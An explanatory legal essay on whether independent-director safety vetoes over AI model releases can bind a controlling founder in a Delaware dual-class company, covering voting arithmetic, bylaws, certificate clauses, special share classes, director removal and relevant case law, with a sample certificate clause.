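# Can a board safety veto bind a controlling shareholder in a dual-class company?

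## What is a board safety veto, and how can a founder outvote everyone else?

A board safety veto is a power to delay or stop the release of an AI model. Independent directors, a board committee, or a body outside the company may hold it. Directors are independent if they have no material tie to management or, under some tests, to the controlling shareholder. The people who run an AI company have strong commercial reasons to release a model once it is ready, and the veto is meant to let someone without those reasons delay or stop the release. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes one example, a committee that can delay a launch until the company has dealt with safety concerns.

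Many technology companies also have a controlling shareholder, often a founder. A controlling shareholder is a person or group with a majority of the votes, or with enough votes and influence to direct the company in practice. Whether a safety veto can bind such a shareholder depends mainly on company law, which for large American companies is usually the law of Delaware, where most of them incorporate.

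### Who decides what in a Delaware company

Delaware law splits power between shareholders, who own the company's stock, and directors, who run the company. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors; powers; number, qualifications, terms and quorum*, a board of directors manages the company's business, or directs the people who manage it, unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation makes an exception. The certificate, the founding document that a company files with the state, overrides the company's bylaws and the board's resolutions. In practice the board appoints a chief executive and other officers to do the daily work and oversees them.

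Shareholders' main power is to elect the directors. They do not vote on products, prices or hiring. Some major transactions need their consent as well as the board's, but business decisions generally belong to the board, according to Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*, the state's own guide. Releasing a model is a business decision, however large its consequences, so even a founder with 90% of the votes normally has no right, as a shareholder, to order a release. A founder who is also chief executive might well give that order, but would do so as an officer, and officers answer to the board.

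Directors act by majority vote. A meeting normally needs more than half of them to be present, and each has one vote unless the certificate gives some directors more. The board can also delegate work to a committee of one or more directors, which under section 141 may use any of the board's powers that a board resolution or the bylaws allow. (Bylaws are the company's internal rules, which rank below the certificate and which shareholders can amend by vote.) A committee cannot change the bylaws, or approve or recommend most matters that need a shareholder vote by statute. Neither limit covers model releases, so a board can leave that decision entirely to a committee.

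But this power can be taken back. A committee has only the authority that a company document gives it, and its members, like other directors, need shareholders' votes to stay on the board.

### What a veto adds to ordinary oversight

Release approval is the decision to allow a finished model to go to customers or the public. Under ordinary board oversight, management makes this decision, and the directors receive reports and ask questions. The directors can replace the chief executive if they lose confidence, and a majority could vote to stop a particular launch. But the model ships unless they intervene, and they may learn of a problem late or not want to fight the chief executive over one product.

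A board safety veto lets a few directors stop a release that the chief executive and most of the board want. In its stronger form, a model cannot be released until a committee approves it, so management has to bring the committee the evidence. A weaker version lets the committee halt a launch that would otherwise go ahead. The committee then has to notice the problem in time, but it still does not need to persuade the rest of the board.

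Anthropic's rules contain some of each, according to Sharma's *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026). The chief executive and another officer make the final decision on whether the company's risk assessments, and the release plans based on them, are adequate. A board committee helps oversee model safety. The board must explicitly approve going ahead when the case for doing so relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to the risks other developers' systems already pose.

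Sharma advises boards to write down who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it, what must change before work resumes and who can override it. Anyone who overrides a pause should have to record the reasons before the release. A veto adds little to oversight if it works only when the chief executive agrees with it. Sharma sees the hard case as one where the company has promised customers a delivery date and reserved the computing capacity, and a delay would cause a revenue shortfall that quarter.

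### How a tenth of the shares can carry most of the votes

By default each share has one vote, and a person needs more than half of the shares to be sure of a majority. The certificate can change this. The Delaware Code's *§ 151. Classes and series of stock; redemption; rights* allows a company to issue classes of stock with full, limited or no voting powers. A dual-class company has two or more classes of shares with different voting power. Typically the public buys shares with one vote each and the founder keeps shares with ten. Renaissance Capital, a firm that researches stock market listings, says ten to one is the most common ratio.

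Suppose that an AI company has a founder with 100 million ten-vote shares, and that public investors own 900 million one-vote shares.

| Holder | Shares | Votes per share | Votes | Part of the equity | Part of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 100 million | 10 | 1,000 million | 10% | 52.6% |
| Public | 900 million | 1 | 900 million | 90% | 47.4% |
| Total | 1,000 million | | 1,900 million | 100% | 100% |

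The company has seven directors, and all shareholders vote together on all seven seats every year. Three independent directors sit on a safety committee. The company may not release a model until at least two of the three approve.

Under the Delaware Code's default rule, which appears shortly after *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders*, the candidates with the most votes win the annual board election. The founder can cast 1,000 million votes for each of seven candidates, while all the other shareholders together can give a rival at most 900 million. The founder's candidates therefore win every seat, although the founder has only a little over half of the votes.

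A certificate can soften this result by providing for cumulative voting, which lets shareholders concentrate their votes on a few candidates. The public in the example would have 6,300 million votes to distribute (900 million times seven seats) and could put 2,100 million on each of three candidates. The founder would have 7,000 million, too few to give five candidates more than 2,100 million each, so the public would take three seats and the founder four. A certificate can also reserve seats for one class of shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes such an arrangement, in which a trust elects a majority of the board. Neither method applies unless the certificate includes it. A founder who wants full control has little reason to add them, and the example company's certificate has neither.

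The founder could sell about 9 million shares and still control the company if each ten-vote share became a one-vote share when sold. If the founder keeps *x* million shares, they carry 10*x* million votes, and everyone else has 1,000 − *x* million. The founder has a majority as long as 10*x* is greater than 1,000 − *x*, which means that *x* must be above 90.9. The founder therefore needs to keep about 91 million shares, or 9.1% of the company. The loss of votes on sale helps the founder keep control. If the sold shares kept their ten votes, the buyers would have those votes, and the founder's majority would end at 95 million shares.

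More generally, a founder whose shares carry *k* votes each, against one for the public's shares, needs just over 1/(*k* + 1) of the equity to outvote everyone else. With 20 votes a share, that is about 4.8%. With 50, it is about 2%. Certain insiders at the software companies C3.ai and Expensify had 50 votes a share, according to Renaissance Capital.

Selling voting shares to raise money can also reduce a founder's share of the votes, and AI companies raise a great deal of money. If the example company issued another 100 million one-vote shares, the founder would lose the majority and hold exactly half of the votes. The company could avoid this by selling shares with no votes, as the social media company Snap did when it went public in 2017.

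Falling below half of the votes would not necessarily end the founder's control, because many investors never vote. If the owners of a fifth of the public's shares don't vote, the rest can cast only 720 million votes. Delaware's conflict-of-interest rules make some allowance for this. For the purposes of section 144 of the Delaware Code, a person with at least a third of the votes can be a controlling stockholder if he or she also has managerial authority over the business and, in effect, as much power as a majority holder.

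### How common these companies are, and why

Dual-class listings used to be rare. Of the 9,343 operating companies that went public in the United States between 1980 and 2025, 961 (10.3%) had a dual-class structure, according to *Initial Public Offerings* (2026) by Jay Ritter, a University of Florida finance professor whose counts other researchers use widely. In 2025 the figure was 37 of 90 (41.1%), the highest in the series. Among technology companies, it jumped from 3 of 53 in 2014 to 14 of 38 in 2015, and was 15 of 31 in 2025.

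Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, start from Ritter's database but filter it differently, and put the 2025 dual-class share at about 35%. They also find that most technology listings since 2020 were dual-class, whereas Ritter's yearly counts for 2020 to 2025 give a share of 45%. This gap matters less because the structure is most common among the biggest companies. By market value, dual-class companies made up close to 95% of technology listings in 2020 through 2022, and again in 2025.

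SpaceX, which listed in June 2026, is the largest of them. According to Adams and Ferreira, Elon Musk has a claim on about 42% of its cash flows and controls more than 80% of its votes. Musk was also to serve as chief executive, chief technology officer and chairman of the company, which Digital Journal's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026) calls a rocket and AI company.

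The main argument for dual-class shares is freedom from short-term pressure. In *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026) point to Warren Buffett at Berkshire Hathaway and the founders of Alphabet, who used their extra votes to fund bets that took a decade to pay off. They add that a company with scattered owners can come under the control of a hired manager who owns none of it, and that a controlling founder prevents this. Founders also worry about losing their jobs. Tesla has a single class of shares, and Adams and Ferreira quote Musk complaining that he did not want to build a "robot army" there and then be out of a job because of proxy advisers, the firms that recommend how shareholders should vote.

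This argument can favor safety. A founder who wants to hold a model back for three months can accept a bad quarter without fearing a shareholder revolt. But the same votes protect a founder who wants to release the model over the safety committee's objections. The main objection to dual-class shares is that no one can remove such a founder. Adams and Ferreira accept that an arrangement that protects founders with good judgment also protects mistaken ones.

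It is less clear how often founders use their votes to stay in office. Adams and Ferreira found that founders who were chief executive at listing and later stepped down did so after an average of 5.2 years at dual-class companies and 5.4 years at single-class ones. But among companies still in the sample seven years after listing, 75% of the dual-class founders were still chief executive, compared with 67% of the single-class founders. Both comparisons are weak evidence about control, since a founder can give up the chief executive's job and keep the votes.

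The evidence on whether investors gain or lose is also inconclusive. In Ritter's data, dual-class technology companies beat similar companies by 18.6 percentage points over their first three years, while single-class ones trailed by 2.4 points. The difference may arise only because founders of promising companies can more easily demand extra votes.

Adams and Ferreira find that the boards of dual-class and single-class companies are similar in size and in the proportion of directors who are not executives. This matters for safety committees because it means that counting a board's outside directors gives little idea of whether one person chose them all.

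In the example company, the three committee members can refuse to approve a model, and the founder has no vote on that decision as a shareholder. But the founder has 1,000 million votes at the next annual meeting, enough to replace all three members with people who will approve the model.

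## Where can a safety veto be written down, and who can erase it?

Instead of replacing the committee's members, a founder could try to repeal the rule that gives them a veto. How hard that is depends on which document contains the rule. The table lists the main options from weakest to strongest, with the votes needed to repeal the veto in the example company.

| Where the veto is | Who creates it | Who can repeal it | Votes needed | How fast |
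|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The board | The board | A majority of directors at a meeting, which can be as few as three | Days |
| Committee mandate | The board | The board, or the founder through a bylaw | As above, or the founder's 52.6% | Days |
| Bylaw | Shareholders, or the board if the certificate allows it | The founder alone, or the board if it has the power | The founder's 52.6%, or a majority of directors | As little as a day on paper |
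| Certificate clause | The board proposes it and shareholders approve it | The board and the founder together | A majority of directors, then the founder's 52.6% | Weeks with a willing board, otherwise after the founder replaces the board |
| Special share class | The board and shareholders, or sometimes the board alone | The board, the founder and the holder of the special share | As for a certificate clause, plus the holder's consent | Never, if the holder refuses |

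### Board resolutions and committee mandates

The simplest veto is a board resolution, a recorded vote of the directors that no model may be released until the safety committee approves it. The board can repeal the resolution by an ordinary majority vote. The example company's quorum is four of its seven directors, so as few as three votes can repeal it. If all seven attend, the four directors outside the committee can outvote the three on it.

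The directors can't solve this with a resolution that is hard to repeal. Section 141(b), in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, lets the certificate or the bylaws, but not a resolution, require more than a majority of directors for a decision. A board also can't easily bind its successors. *CA, Inc. v. AFSCME Employees Pension Plan* (Jacobs, 2008) describes how Quickturn's directors adopted a takeover defense that a newly elected board could not switch off for six months. The Delaware Supreme Court struck it down in 1998 because a new board has full power to manage the company unless the certificate limits that power, and Quickturn's certificate did not. A resolution that stopped later boards from repealing a safety veto for five years would face the same objection.

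A committee mandate sets out the committee's members, powers and procedures. It can give the committee a right to see test results or require written reasons for each decision. These terms make a veto work better but do little to make it last, because the board can take back the committee's powers by the same kind of vote that granted them.

Shareholders can also directly abolish a committee that the board created by passing a bylaw. Jacobs cites an earlier ruling, *Hollinger*, for the point that they may do this without unlawfully interfering with the board's authority. Courts can still block such a bylaw if a controlling shareholder uses it unfairly.

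### Bylaws, and what they may tell a board to do

A bylaw outranks a resolution, so a board with no power to amend the bylaws cannot remove a veto written there, but the founder easily can. Section 109(a), in the Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter, gives shareholders the power to adopt, amend and repeal bylaws. The certificate may give directors the same power, but shareholders keep theirs. The founder can therefore repeal the bylaw with 1,000 million votes at a meeting. The founder may also be able to repeal it by written consent, where shareholders act by signature without a meeting. Delaware allows this unless the certificate rules it out, though a listed company usually has to notify its other shareholders before the change takes effect.

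Delaware law also limits what a bylaw can contain, and *CA v. AFSCME* is the leading case. A union pension fund that owned shares in CA, a software company, proposed a bylaw requiring the board to reimburse the reasonable expenses of shareholders who ran rival candidates for the board, as long as the rivals contested fewer than half of the seats up for election and won at least one. CA wanted to leave the proposal out of its mailing to shareholders. The federal Securities and Exchange Commission asked the Delaware Supreme Court whether shareholders could adopt such a bylaw on their own, and whether it would break Delaware law.

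Jacobs, who wrote the court's opinion, answered yes to both questions. Bylaws may set how a board makes decisions but may not dictate particular business decisions. The pension fund's bylaw was about process, even though it would cost the company money, because its purpose was to regulate elections. Its fault was that it made no exception for cases where the directors' duties to the company might require them to refuse payment, for instance if a competitor's allies had won seats to get trade secrets.

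The court declined to draw a general line between process and substance, so it is unclear how it would treat a safety bylaw. A bylaw banning the release of any model that scores above a certain level on a hacking test looks like a business decision. A bylaw requiring the safety committee to approve each release looks more like process, and section 141(c) expressly allows bylaws to give a committee the board's powers. Jacobs also relies on *Frantz*, a 1985 ruling that upheld a shareholder bylaw under which the board could act only if every director attended and agreed. A bylaw that requires only two votes from a committee would therefore probably be valid as well.

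The need for exceptions is harder to deal with. Suppose the company will go bankrupt unless it releases a model, the committee refuses, and the other four directors believe that refusing breaches the board's duties. The committee's defenders could reply that its members are directors with the same duties, and that the bylaw leaves them free to approve the release. A court might accept this, but a cautious lawyer would still add an exception for cases in which the full board finds that its duties require a release. The four directors outside the committee, all chosen by the founder, could then use that exception to override the veto.

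*CA v. AFSCME* limits the founder as well. The founder probably could not use a bylaw to order the board to release a particular model, because that would dictate a business decision. A bylaw that governs the board's process would be more useful. The bylaw in *Frantz* also required all the directors to ratify anything a committee did. If the safety committee has only the weaker power to halt a launch, a founder who copied that rule could make every halt depend on the agreement of all seven directors.

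### Why the founder cannot amend the certificate alone

Jacobs noted that supporters of the pension fund's rule could try to put it in CA's certificate instead. Section 102(b)(1) of the Delaware Code lets a certificate limit directors' powers, as long as the limit is not contrary to state law. If a certificate gives some of the board's authority to other people, section 141(a) also gives them the duties that come with that authority. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Invalidates Governance Rights in Stockholder Agreement* (2024), the law firm Goodwin took the view that most or all of the limits on a board that a court had rejected in a contract with a shareholder would have been valid in the certificate.

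A clause in the certificate is also harder to repeal, because the founder needs the board's help. Section 242(b)(1), in the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* subchapter, requires the board to first adopt a resolution that sets out the amendment and declares it advisable. Shareholders must then approve it by a majority of all the votes in existence, which the founder can supply alone. But Open Casebook, an online law textbook, explains that a company cannot amend its certificate against the will of its board, so even a shareholder with 90% of the votes can't start the process. Under section 242(c), the board's resolution can also reserve the right to abandon the amendment after shareholders approve it but before it takes effect.

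This protects the veto only while enough directors want to keep it. In the example company, the founder elects all seven directors. If four favor repeal, they can propose it and the founder can vote it through. If the board refuses, the founder can elect different directors at the next annual meeting and have them propose it.

Replacing the board might not take a year. A court opinion on FindLaw describes a dispute over the board of Certified Diabetic Services, a Delaware company. People who said they held most of its shares claimed to have removed three directors, cut the board to two seats and filled both, all through written consents they signed and delivered on one day in June 1999. Whether a founder can move this fast depends on the company's rules for removing directors, which the certificate can tighten.

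### Making the clause harder to repeal

Section 102(b)(4) lets the certificate require a larger vote than the statute does, whether from shareholders, one class of shares or directors. Under Section 242(b)(4), only that larger vote can remove the requirement. Otherwise, a founder could use an ordinary majority to repeal the requirement and then the veto.

Suppose the example company's certificate requires two-thirds of all votes, or about 1,267 million, to repeal the veto. The founder has 1,000 million votes and needs another 267 million from the public, or 30% of the public's shares. If a fifth of the public's shares don't vote, the founder needs 37% of the rest.

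The certificate of incorporation could require a class vote to remove the veto, meaning that the holders of one class of shares would have to approve the change separately. If the public's shares had a class vote, the founder would need the votes of more than half of them. The founder might well get those votes, because a veto that keeps a profitable model off the market costs public shareholders money. A class vote would be a better defense against a founder acting alone, but it would not help much if the founder and the public shareholders both wanted the model released.

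The statute requires some class votes automatically, but probably not this one. Under section 242(b)(2), the holders of a class get a separate vote if an amendment would harm the "powers, preferences, or special rights" of their shares. The Delaware Supreme Court read these words narrowly in 2024. Fox, the media company, had amended its certificate to protect its officers from some claims for damages, and holders of its non-voting shares argued that they were owed a class vote. The court disagreed, because the ability to sue officers is not a special right of one class of shares. On this reading, a committee's power to block a model isn't one either, so the company would have to write the public's class vote into the certificate.

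Another option is to give some directors more votes than others, which section 141(d) allows only in the certificate. If each committee member in the example company had two votes and the other four directors had one each, the committee would hold six of the ten votes. No one could then propose repealing the veto without at least one committee member's support. The certificate could limit the extra votes to model releases and changes to the veto, so that the committee did not run the whole company. But the extra votes belong to whoever holds the seats, and the founder decides who holds them.

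One vacant seat can change which side wins a board vote. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the certificate that Anthropic had before its planned listing. Under it, an outside trust could fill four of the seven board seats, and the chief executive could break ties. One of the trust's seats had been vacant since May, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three others. If the two groups had disagreed, the chief executive's side would have won.

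### A share that exists to say no

The strongest option is to create a special class of shares, perhaps a single share with no right to dividends, and give it to someone outside the founder's control. The share can carry a right to choose the committee's members, a right to block repeal, or both. Section 242(b)(2) protects this class much better than it protects the public's shares. An amendment that takes away the special share's own powers harms that class, so it needs the holder's approval even if the certificate gives the holder no vote. The holder can therefore block such an amendment when all 1,900 million ordinary votes support it.

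A company can create such a class by amending its certificate. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes how the company did this at the end of a funding round, creating Class T stock for the trust alone. A board can also create a class without a shareholder vote if the certificate gives it "blank-check" authority to issue preferred shares on terms it chooses. According to Milbank's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rejects Validity of “New Wave” Stockholder Agreement Terms*, a board with this authority could issue a "golden share" with voting and appointment rights, and the share's terms would become part of the certificate.

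Founders can use special shares too. Anthropic's listing plan includes one Class F share for a company owned by its seven co-founders. The share will carry 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and issuing new shares cannot dilute that percentage (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

The automatic class vote may also give little protection if a special share's terms let others override its holder. The pre-listing certificate that loops describes allowed Class T to become ordinary stock only if the trust and large majorities of several share classes agreed. An earlier forum post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, reported that changing the trust's terms required a special voting threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the listing documents as letting the founders and employees together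 overrule the trust.

### A model clause

The example company could put the following article in its certificate. The article is in plain language, and a lawyer would need to define several of its terms.

1. The company may not release a covered model until at least two of the three members of the safety committee vote to approve it. No other director, officer or shareholder may give this approval.
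2. A covered model is one that crosses a danger threshold in the committee's published policy. The committee must review the policy every year.
3. The board has seven seats. The holder of the Class S share elects the three directors who make up the safety committee, and all other shareholders elect the other four. There is one Class S share, with no right to dividends, and its holder must be independent of the founder and of investors.
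4. If a committee seat stays empty for 60 days, the remaining committee members fill it until the Class S holder does.
5. No one may change, repeal or escape this article, whether by amendment, merger, conversion, a move to another state or any other means, without the votes of six directors and the written consent of the Class S holder. These are in addition to any vote that the law requires.
6. The article ends after five years unless the Class S holder renews it.

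Four unfriendly directors could not repeal the veto or shut down the committee by resolution, because a resolution cannot override the certificate. The founder could not do so through a bylaw either, regardless of voting power, because Section 109(b) of the Delaware Code allows only bylaws that are consistent with the certificate.

An amendment would need six directors to propose it, so at least two of the three committee members would have to agree, and then the Class S holder would have to consent. The founder could not remove the six-director rule first, because section 242(b)(4) requires the same six votes to remove it. The clause also fixes the board at seven seats, because if the bylaws set the number, the founder could add ten seats, fill them with allies and easily find six votes.

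The founder could also try to dilute the Class S holder by creating more Class S shares and giving them to a friend. Section 242(b)(2) normally requires a class to approve any increase in its authorized shares, so the holder could refuse. The clause requires the holder's consent to any change in the article because the automatic class vote may not cover all of it. That vote would protect the right to elect three directors, which belongs to the share, but after the Fox ruling a court might decide that the rule about releases belongs to the committee and is not protected.

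Replacing the committee would also be difficult. Under section 141(k), only the class that elected a director can remove that director without cause. The founder might still try to show cause, such as serious misconduct.

The reference to conversions comes from a 2024 case about The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company. Its certificate required two-thirds of the votes to amend or repeal certain provisions, and its chief executive controlled about 49%. The board proposed converting the company into a Nevada corporation, which by statute needed only a simple majority. Vice Chancellor Fioravanti held that the two-thirds rule did not apply because a conversion was not the kind of amendment it covered. A founder could try to use a conversion to get around a veto clause that mentioned only amendments, and a merger can also eliminate the rights of a class.

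Section 111 allows lawsuits to enforce a certificate in the Court of Chancery, Delaware's court for company disputes. If the company released a covered model without approval, the Class S holder would be an obvious plaintiff. The founder might argue that the approval clause takes too much power from the board to be lawful. The holder would have a good reply in *CA v. AFSCME*, where the court treated the certificate as the proper place to limit directors' discretion. The outcome is still uncertain, because that case was about election expenses and section 102(b)(1) bars certificate clauses that are contrary to state law.

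The Class S share is the clause's weakest point. If the founder can influence the share's holder, or the people who choose the holder's trustees, most of the other protections no longer matter.

### The cost of locking it in

If a founder cannot repeal the veto, the founder also cannot correct the committee's mistakes in using it. The committee might refuse a model that is safer than the one already on sale, or delay an update that fixes a dangerous fault. It might be so cautious that customers move to a competitor with weaker safeguards. Shareholders would normally vote out bad directors, but here they could not, and the Class S holder would lose no money from a mistake.

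It is probably best to lock in who decides but keep the standards easy to change. AI developers' tests go out of date quickly, and a threshold in the certificate could become useless, or block harmless models, within a year or two. The model clause therefore keeps thresholds in the committee's policy. Section 102(d) allows a certificate to depend on outside facts, including a decision by a named body, if the certificate clearly explains how those facts apply. However, a timid committee could set its thresholds so high that the veto never applies.

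The five-year limit involves a similar tradeoff. A bad rule will end without six directors having to agree, but the founder has a date to wait for. The veto could also lapse because the holder was disorganized or had no trustees at the time. A company more worried about losing the veto could reverse the default, so that the article continues unless the holder ends it.

The same concern about inaction explains the rule on empty seats. A full committee that favors a release can easily give the two approvals needed. With one seat empty, both remaining members must agree, and with two empty, no covered model can be released. Anthropic's vacancy lasted for months, so this could easily happen.

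The founder also has to agree to the clause, because adopting it takes an ordinary board resolution and a majority of the votes, and the founder holds that majority. Founders are most likely to agree when they need something in return, such as money from investors who care about safety, or when they want to reassure employees and governments that a promise will hold. A founder who already objects to the committee's decisions has little reason to vote for the clause.

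## Can the founder remove the directors who say no?

A founder who can't repeal the veto, or doesn't want to be seen trying, can instead replace the directors who hold it. At the example company, the founder can do this without waiting for the annual meeting.

### The rule on removal

Under the basic rule in section 141(k) of the Delaware Code (*§ 141. Board of directors*), the holders of a majority of the shares entitled to vote for directors can remove any director, or the whole board, with or without cause. "Without cause" means the founder doesn't have to accuse the directors of anything. If some shares carry extra votes, the majority is counted by votes instead of shares under section 212(a). The founder has 1,000 million votes and needs just over 950 million.

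Removing a director requires a majority of all votes, including those of investors who never vote. A founder with 45% of the votes can probably win an annual election because turnout is low, but can't remove a director without other shareholders' votes.

The statute makes exceptions for three kinds of company:

- **Staggered boards.** Shareholders elect only some of the directors each year, usually a third, for three-year terms. Unless the certificate provides otherwise, shareholders can remove these directors only for cause. An honest refusal to approve a model is unlikely to count.
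- **Cumulative voting.** Shareholders can't remove one director without cause if the votes against removal would be enough to elect that director in a cumulative vote for the whole board. With seven seats, a little over an eighth of the votes is enough. In the example company that is about 238 million votes, or 26% of the public's shares.
- **Directors elected by a separate class.** As with the Class S directors in the model clause, only that class can remove them without cause.

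### Two protections that failed in court

Vaalco Energy, an oil producer, replaced its staggered board with annual elections around 2010 but tried to keep the protection a staggered board gives directors. Its certificate and bylaws still allowed shareholders to remove directors only for cause. Vaalco relied on that rule when a group of shareholders set out to remove some of the directors in late 2015. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that the rule was void, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *In re Vaalco Energy, Inc. Stockholder Litigation* (2016).

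Vaalco's best argument was that the statute lets a company divide its directors into "1, 2 or 3 classes", so a board with a single class could count as staggered. Laster found this nearly contradictory and added that Vaalco had never shown it had such a board. Vaalco also pointed to about 175 other companies with similar rules. Insurance Journal's *Judge Throws Out ‘Everybody Does It’ Defense in Shareholder Class Action* (2016) reports that Laster compared this argument to a child's plea that all the other kids are doing it.

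The example company also elects its whole board every year, so a clause in its certificate letting shareholders remove safety committee members only for cause would probably fail too.

In response to the Vaalco ruling, Nutrisystem, a weight-loss company, stopped requiring cause to remove a director, but it kept a bylaw requiring two-thirds of all votes. Vice Chancellor Glasscock struck that down as well in *Frechter v. Zier* (2017). Under the statute, a majority "may" remove directors, and Nutrisystem argued that this wording allowed bylaws to require a larger vote. Glasscock replied that shareholders may choose whether to use the power, but a bylaw can't take it away from a simple majority.

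A two-thirds rule in the certificate is more likely to be upheld, because section 102(b)(4) allows the certificate to require larger votes and Glasscock considered only a bylaw. K&L Gates' *Chancery Court Decision, Invalidating Supermajority Director Removal Bylaw, Has Broad Implications* (2017) concludes that such a clause should be valid. The founder of the example company would then need some of the public's votes to remove a committee member mid-term, but could still replace that member at the next annual meeting without them.

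### A removal, step by step

Suppose the committee refuses to approve a model, and the certificate has no special protections.

1. **The founder signs a written consent.** It removes the three committee members and elects three replacements. Section 228 requires no advance notice. The removal takes effect when the founder delivers the signed consent to the company, so this step can take an hour.
2. **The new directors take their seats.** The founder's consent has already filled the vacancies. Section 223 also lets the four remaining directors fill them by majority vote, unless the certificate or bylaws provide otherwise.
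3. **The new board meets.** The bylaws set the notice period, which was 24 hours for special meetings at the broadcaster CBS in 2018. If all seven directors agree in writing, they can act without a meeting.
4. **The board dissolves the committee, or appoints the new directors to it.** If a bylaw created the committee, the founder can repeal it in the same consent as the removals. Keeping the committee may look better, since the new members can approve the model and the company can truthfully say that its safety committee did so.

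The model could be on sale the next day. If the other four directors object, the founder can remove them too.

Section 228 of Delaware's corporation law requires the company to give "prompt notice" to shareholders who did not sign the consent, but it sets no number of days and does not require the founder to give reasons. A federal rule looks like a bigger obstacle because, according to the text on FindLaw, a listed company must send shareholders an information statement at least 20 calendar days before "corporate action" by written consent. If that applied here, the old committee would stay in place for about three weeks.

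A federal rule delays action by written consent until 20 days after the company sends shareholders an information statement, but it probably doesn't apply to a founder acting alone. In May 2018 National Amusements, the Redstone family's company, used its roughly 80% of CBS's votes to change CBS's bylaws by written consent. CBS argued that the change could not take effect for 20 days. Lewkow, Tiger and Ho (2018), in *Lessons From the CBS-NAI Dispute*, report that the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission told CBS, without giving reasons, that they could not agree with its legal conclusions. Lewkow and his coauthors, whose firm represented National Amusements, think the staff may have accepted that the rule covers only consents in which the company itself is involved. Otherwise a hostile board could block its shareholders by never mailing the statement.

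They add that the answer might differ if management or the board had been involved. This matters for a founder who is also chief executive, because if the company's own lawyers drafted the consent, the removed directors could argue that the 20 days applied.

Other shareholders may learn the details late. National Amusements delivered a later consent on September 9 as part of a settlement. CBS announced the settlement in a filing on September 10, but its *Schedule 14C Information Statement* (2018), which describes the consent, is dated October 10.

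A lawsuit can delay the replacement of directors. On June 16, 2016, National Amusements (2016) announced that it had removed five directors of the media company Viacom and elected five others. It also asked the Court of Chancery, under section 225, to confirm quickly that the change was valid. According to Fortune (2016), such a case would let the old board stay in place temporarily but bar it from unusual decisions. At an AI company, the old safety committee could presumably keep refusing the model until the court ruled.

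### How much time other rules buy

The table shows how soon the founder could replace two of the three committee members, which is enough to get a model approved. It assumes the other directors can't change the committee's membership themselves.

| Rule in the certificate | What the founder has to do | Earliest change |
|---|---|---|
| No special protection | Sign a written consent | The same day |
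| No written consent | Vote at a meeting | About 10 days if someone friendly can call one, otherwise up to 13 months or so |
| Staggered board, with one committee member up for election each year | Win two annual elections | One to just over two years |
| A separate class elects the committee members | Persuade that class, or show cause | No fixed date |

If the certificate bars written consent, the founder needs a shareholder meeting. Only the board, or someone the certificate or bylaws authorize, can call a special meeting, and the company must normally give at least ten days' notice. If the board refuses and the founder has no right to call a meeting, the founder has to wait for the annual one. The Court of Chancery can order that meeting once the company is 30 days past the scheduled date or, if it never set a date, 13 months past the last annual meeting.

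A staggered board delays the founder longer, but how much longer depends on which seats the committee members hold. If all three are up for election together, the founder may be able to replace them at one annual meeting. *Doubling Down on Plain Language* (2017) explains that staggered boards deter hostile takeovers because most bidders won't keep an offer open for the 13 months that can pass between meetings. A founder has no offer to keep open and can wait. But a model held back for a year may be obsolete by then, so the delay could still make the veto effective.

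The staggered terms need to be in the certificate. Section 141(d) also allows them in a bylaw, but the founder could repeal the bylaw and then remove the directors without cause.

A separate class of stock, like the one Anthropic's trust uses to elect directors, gives the best protection. If a director elected by that class leaves, section 223 lets the class's remaining directors fill the seat, unless the certificate or bylaws provide otherwise.

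### Quieter ways to change the answer

All of these rules protect a director's seat on the board, not a seat on the committee. Directors can't remove a colleague from the board, as Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* explains, but they normally choose who sits on its committees. The four directors outside the safety committee could vote to replace its members with three of themselves. The old members would still be directors, but with no special say over models. Shareholders don't vote on the change, so nobody has to send them a notice under section 228. This works even if the board is staggered or a separate class elected the old members, unless the certificate reserves the committee's seats for that class's directors.

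The founder can also enlarge the board. The bylaws fix the number of directors unless the certificate does. Suppose all seven directors support the veto and have staggered terms, so the founder can't remove them. The founder could amend the bylaws to create eight more seats and fill them with allies. The allies would outvote the original directors eight to seven and could then choose a new committee. If the certificate allows written consent and doesn't give the board the sole right to fill new seats, this could take a day. Shrinking the board is harder. In *Kurz v. Holbrook* (2010), the Court of Chancery struck down a bylaw that would have reduced the number of seats.

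The founder's least conspicuous option is to wait until a director's term ends and nominate someone else. The founder still has to elect a successor, because under section 141(b) directors stay in office until someone replaces them. But boards change often, so an outsider may not be able to tell whether a director retired or was replaced for saying no.

### Does independence protect a director?

A director can be independent in law and still serve only as long as the founder likes, although companies often present independent directors as a check on the founder. The tests of independence concern a director's ties to the founder, not who can end the director's term. Section 144 of the Delaware Code, which deals with conflicts of interest, provides that a director's nomination or election by a conflicted party is not, by itself, evidence that the director is conflicted too. This is understandable,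 since in a company with a controlling shareholder almost every director owes the seat to that person.

Independence may still make a director more willing to refuse. Someone with a secure reputation and no need for the fees can vote against releasing a model and accept losing the seat. Frederic Salerno, Viacom's lead independent director and a former finance chief of Verizon, had publicly opposed the Redstones' earlier attempts to assert control. He was one of the five directors they removed. National Amusements said that none of the five replacements had ties to it, to Viacom or to the Redstone family trusts. A founder could likewise replace independent safety committee members who oppose a release with equally independent ones who favor it.

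Defenders of independent directors can reply that removing them harms the founder. Salerno called the Viacom removals "brazen" and sued the same day, according to MediaPost's *Viacom Sues Over National Amusements' Viacom Board Members' Removal*. A founder who fired a safety committee just before a launch could expect similar publicity, and might also lose researchers, customers or the goodwill of regulators. If the founder thinks this harm would outweigh the profit from an early release, the veto will hold even though the founder has the votes to defeat it.

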